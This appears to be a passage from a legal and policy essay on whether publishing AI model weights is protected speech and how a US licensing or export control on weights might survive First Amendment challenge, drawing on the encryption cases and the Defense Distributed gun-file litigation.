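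Some of the causes of that retreat also apply to weights. Faster computers made the 40-bit limit useless, and better training methods are making limits based on training compute useless too, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Foreign competition is an even bigger obstacle to controlling weights than it was to controlling encryption, because American companies don't dominate open weights as they once dominated business software. Withholding their models would slow the rest of the world less. The encryption rules therefore had a better chance of working than an American ban on publishing weights would have today, even though they addressed a lesser danger.

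Encryption controls had other problems that don't apply to model weights. Programmers anywhere could reproduce strong encryption cheaply, while only a few organisations can train a leading model. An agreement among the countries where those organisations work is therefore more plausible than an agreement to contain a mathematical idea. It would have to include China, which isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group through which the United States coordinated its encryption rules with other countries.

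Delaying the spread of encryption in the 1990s helped intelligence agencies but left ordinary users more exposed. Delaying the release of a model that is good at hacking could instead give defenders time to repair software, provided no equally good foreign model is already public.

### Whether weights are speech

A weight control could fail in court even if it is useful. Opponents of such controls often cite the encryption rulings to argue that "code is speech". Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) that those rulings were much narrower and held only that code can be speech. In his reading, protection for a particular piece of code depends on whether people use it to communicate and on whether the government is regulating that communication or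 what the code does.

The judges in the encryption cases protected source code because programmers read it and use it to explain ideas to each other. Rozenshtein shows how weights differ from source code using a toy model, which has far fewer weights than the billions in a real one. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code that creates the model, but its weights are just a list of numbers that even an expert can't interpret without running the model or analysing it with sophisticated software.

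Rozenshtein argues that weights don't become speech just because they may be the best way to convey information about the model. He uses an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, almost anything would be speech, because everything conveys information about itself.

Researchers study weights, and some learn how a model works by tracing what particular groups of numbers do. Biologists also learn a great deal from virus samples, but few people would call shipping a virus speech. Rozenshtein also considers the argument that weights are scientific data, a compressed description of the material the model learned from. He accepts some truth in this, but thinks it matters less than the fact that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something.

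Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. If someone published weights mainly to protest AI regulation, a court would treat the act as expressive, though the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message. Restricting weights might also violate the rights of people who want to use the model. Similarly, the government can't ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its machine code.

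The exception for users is the weakest part of the argument. Rozenshtein answers that hundreds of millions of people already use models without having the weights. That is a good answer for someone who wants help with an email, but it is much less convincing for a researcher who needs to inspect a model or a novelist who cannot get a closed model to write a lawful but violent scene. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment constrains limits on both publishing and using open models. If courts recognise a right to use them, a ban on publication could be hard to separate from a ban on use.

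Other writers take the First Amendment problem more seriously. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the government that any restrictions on open models might need to be tailored to satisfy the First Amendment. Paradis (2024) starts from *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which a Supreme Court majority indicated that social media companies exercise protected editorial judgment when they choose what to show users. Paradis thinks lawmakers' focus on AI models raises urgent First Amendment questions, at least for language models. Developers do make choices about what their models will say, but officials would not be targeting those choices if they restricted a model because it could break into networks.

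*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article co-written by Rozenshtein, considered a proposed California law that critics said would make it harder to distribute weights freely. The article called the First Amendment criticism of the law "quite weak", although its writers disagreed about whether the law was a good idea.

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher similarly think that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, though it probably protects the algorithms behind a model. They overstate the ruling in Bernstein's case when they say that the appeals court denied protection to object code, because Judge Fletcher left that question open.

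On Rozenshtein's view, requiring a licence to publish a paper on a new training method, or the source code that carries it out, would raise a serious First Amendment problem, while requiring one to publish the resulting model's weights generally would not. A control that covered only weights would therefore be easier to defend in court. A rich foreign laboratory could still use the paper to train its own model, but a small criminal group could not, so the control would still affect the people against whom it has the most chance of working.

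Rozenshtein's reading of the encryption cases is persuasive, but courts do not have to adopt it. Even if a court ruled that weights are speech, it could still uphold controls on them. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

A court that followed the reasoning in Peter Junger's encryption case would ask whether the harm was real and whether the rule would reduce it directly and materially. Officials would then have to address foreign availability, and they would struggle to justify blocking an American model weaker than one already available from China. They would have a much better case if the American model was well ahead.

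### Licensing and prior restraint

If weights are speech, a licence requirement for publishing them is a prior restraint, like the encryption rules that Bernstein challenged. Courts distrust prior restraints because an official can silence somebody by refusing to answer a licence application, and because the public never finds out what it missed.

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint on AI. Classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint, which is presumed unconstitutional unless the research poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Requiring government approval before a company releases a model would be an administrative prior restraint, which they expect courts to allow if the procedure is fair.

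The usual standard for a fair procedure comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Applied to a licence for publishing weights, it would require these safeguards:

- officials must approve the release or go to court within a short, fixed period;
- a judge must decide quickly;
- the government must prove that it is entitled to stop the release.

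The encryption rules of the 1990s failed on all three. The Supreme Court has since been more lenient with permit schemes that don't depend on the content of speech, such as permits for large gatherings in a park. These schemes still need clear standards and court review, but they don't have to meet the *Freedman* deadlines.

It isn't obvious which of these standards would apply to weights. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network measures what the model does, while the accuracy of its instructions for making a virus is much closer to content. The biological danger may be more serious, but a licence based on it could be harder to defend.

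Because it is unclear whether weights are speech, Vagle proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections from the start. This is sensible even for officials who expect courts to rule that weights are not speech. Without the protections, a single adverse ruling could strike down the whole system, perhaps during a dispute over a dangerous model. If the officials turned out to be right, the protections would still be worth having because they limit an administration's power to punish a developer it dislikes.

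A system of this kind might require a developer to submit its most capable models 30 days before publishing them. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did nothing in that time, the developer could publish. To stop a release, BIS would have to persuade a judge that the model gave people a specific dangerous ability that existing open models did not. The judge could examine sensitive test results in private.

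The drawback of these safeguards is that the government would have to prove its case before publication, when the evidence may be incomplete, and a mistaken approval would be permanent. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing a short extension when early tests were alarming, but removing it entirely would require giving officials the open-ended power that made the encryption rules vulnerable.

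BIS couldn't create all of this alone, because the 2018 Act exempts its decisions from most ordinary judicial review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Mark and Scher also think new legislation is necessary, partly because the major questions doctrine requires agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. They worry that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow to keep up with AI.

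Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, similarly finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Cremean is more confident that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. That confidence is reasonable for ordinary goods and private transfers, where judges have long deferred to the government on national security, but it is harder to justify for a new rule that stops Americans from publishing something.

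### Defense Distributed and the gun files

The closest later precedent concerns files for making guns. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, posted files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working single-shot plastic pistol. The pistol had no serial number, so police couldn't trace it. The State Department told the company that posting the files might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. The company took them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies remained on other sites.

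Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on its speech. In 2016, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. It thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the harm to the company, and didn't decide whether the files were speech. One judge dissented on First Amendment grounds.

The State Department then reversed its position. In a settlement made public in July 2018, it agreed to let the company publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs. A group of states sued within weeks, and on 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle temporarily blocked the government from carrying out the settlement. In November 2019 he ruled that the State Department had acted unlawfully, in part because it had not given a reasoned explanation for its reversal. He based the decision on administrative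 law, so it did not settle the First Amendment question either.

Meanwhile, the government was moving most civilian firearms from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. After the move, the ordinary rule for published material would have let anyone post the gun files without a licence. Commerce closed that gap in January 2020 by adding an exception to § 734.7 of its regulations. A file posted on a public website stays controlled if a machine can use it, with little or no further work, to make a firearm or its frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. Lasnik blocked the transfer of the files that March, but an appeals court reversed his order in April 2021. It held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions under the ordinary law on agency procedure.

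The exception for gunmaking files shows how BIS might write a rule for weights. It covers files that are ready to operate a machine, but not books or general discussion of gunmaking. A similar exception for weights could be limited to ready-to-run files for models with specified dangerous abilities, which would exclude papers and training code. The 2021 decision suggests that challengers to such a rule would have to rely mainly on the Constitution.

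The precedent has limits. A gun file has one obvious use, while the same weights can help a student with homework and a criminal with a cyberattack. Commerce was also continuing a control that the State Department already had, whereas a rule for published weights would be new. The gun files are still easy to find, so the exception is poor evidence that such a rule can contain something that has already spread.

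A related dispute has produced the most important recent ruling on whether code is speech. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing guns to anyone in the state who wasn't a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in February 2026 in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey (Krause, 2026, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*). According to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, the court said the First Amendment can cover some code, but code isn't speech simply because people wrote it.

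Both sides can find support in this ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) said it improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, if they could persuade judges that the code was expressive. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from a gun-control group, stressed that the Constitution had not prevented New Jersey from protecting the public. For weights, the ruling helps the government more. Defense Distributed lost because it did not provide enough facts to show that its files were expressive, and that would be harder for a developer to show for weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads. A researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can study how a model works would probably have the best chance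 of showing it.

In April, the Third Circuit declined to revisit its ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). In August, the company asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with further signs of expressiveness (Defense Distributed, 2026). A win for the company would strengthen the position of people who publish source code, but it might not help people who publish weights, because they would still have to show that weights communicate something to a human reader.
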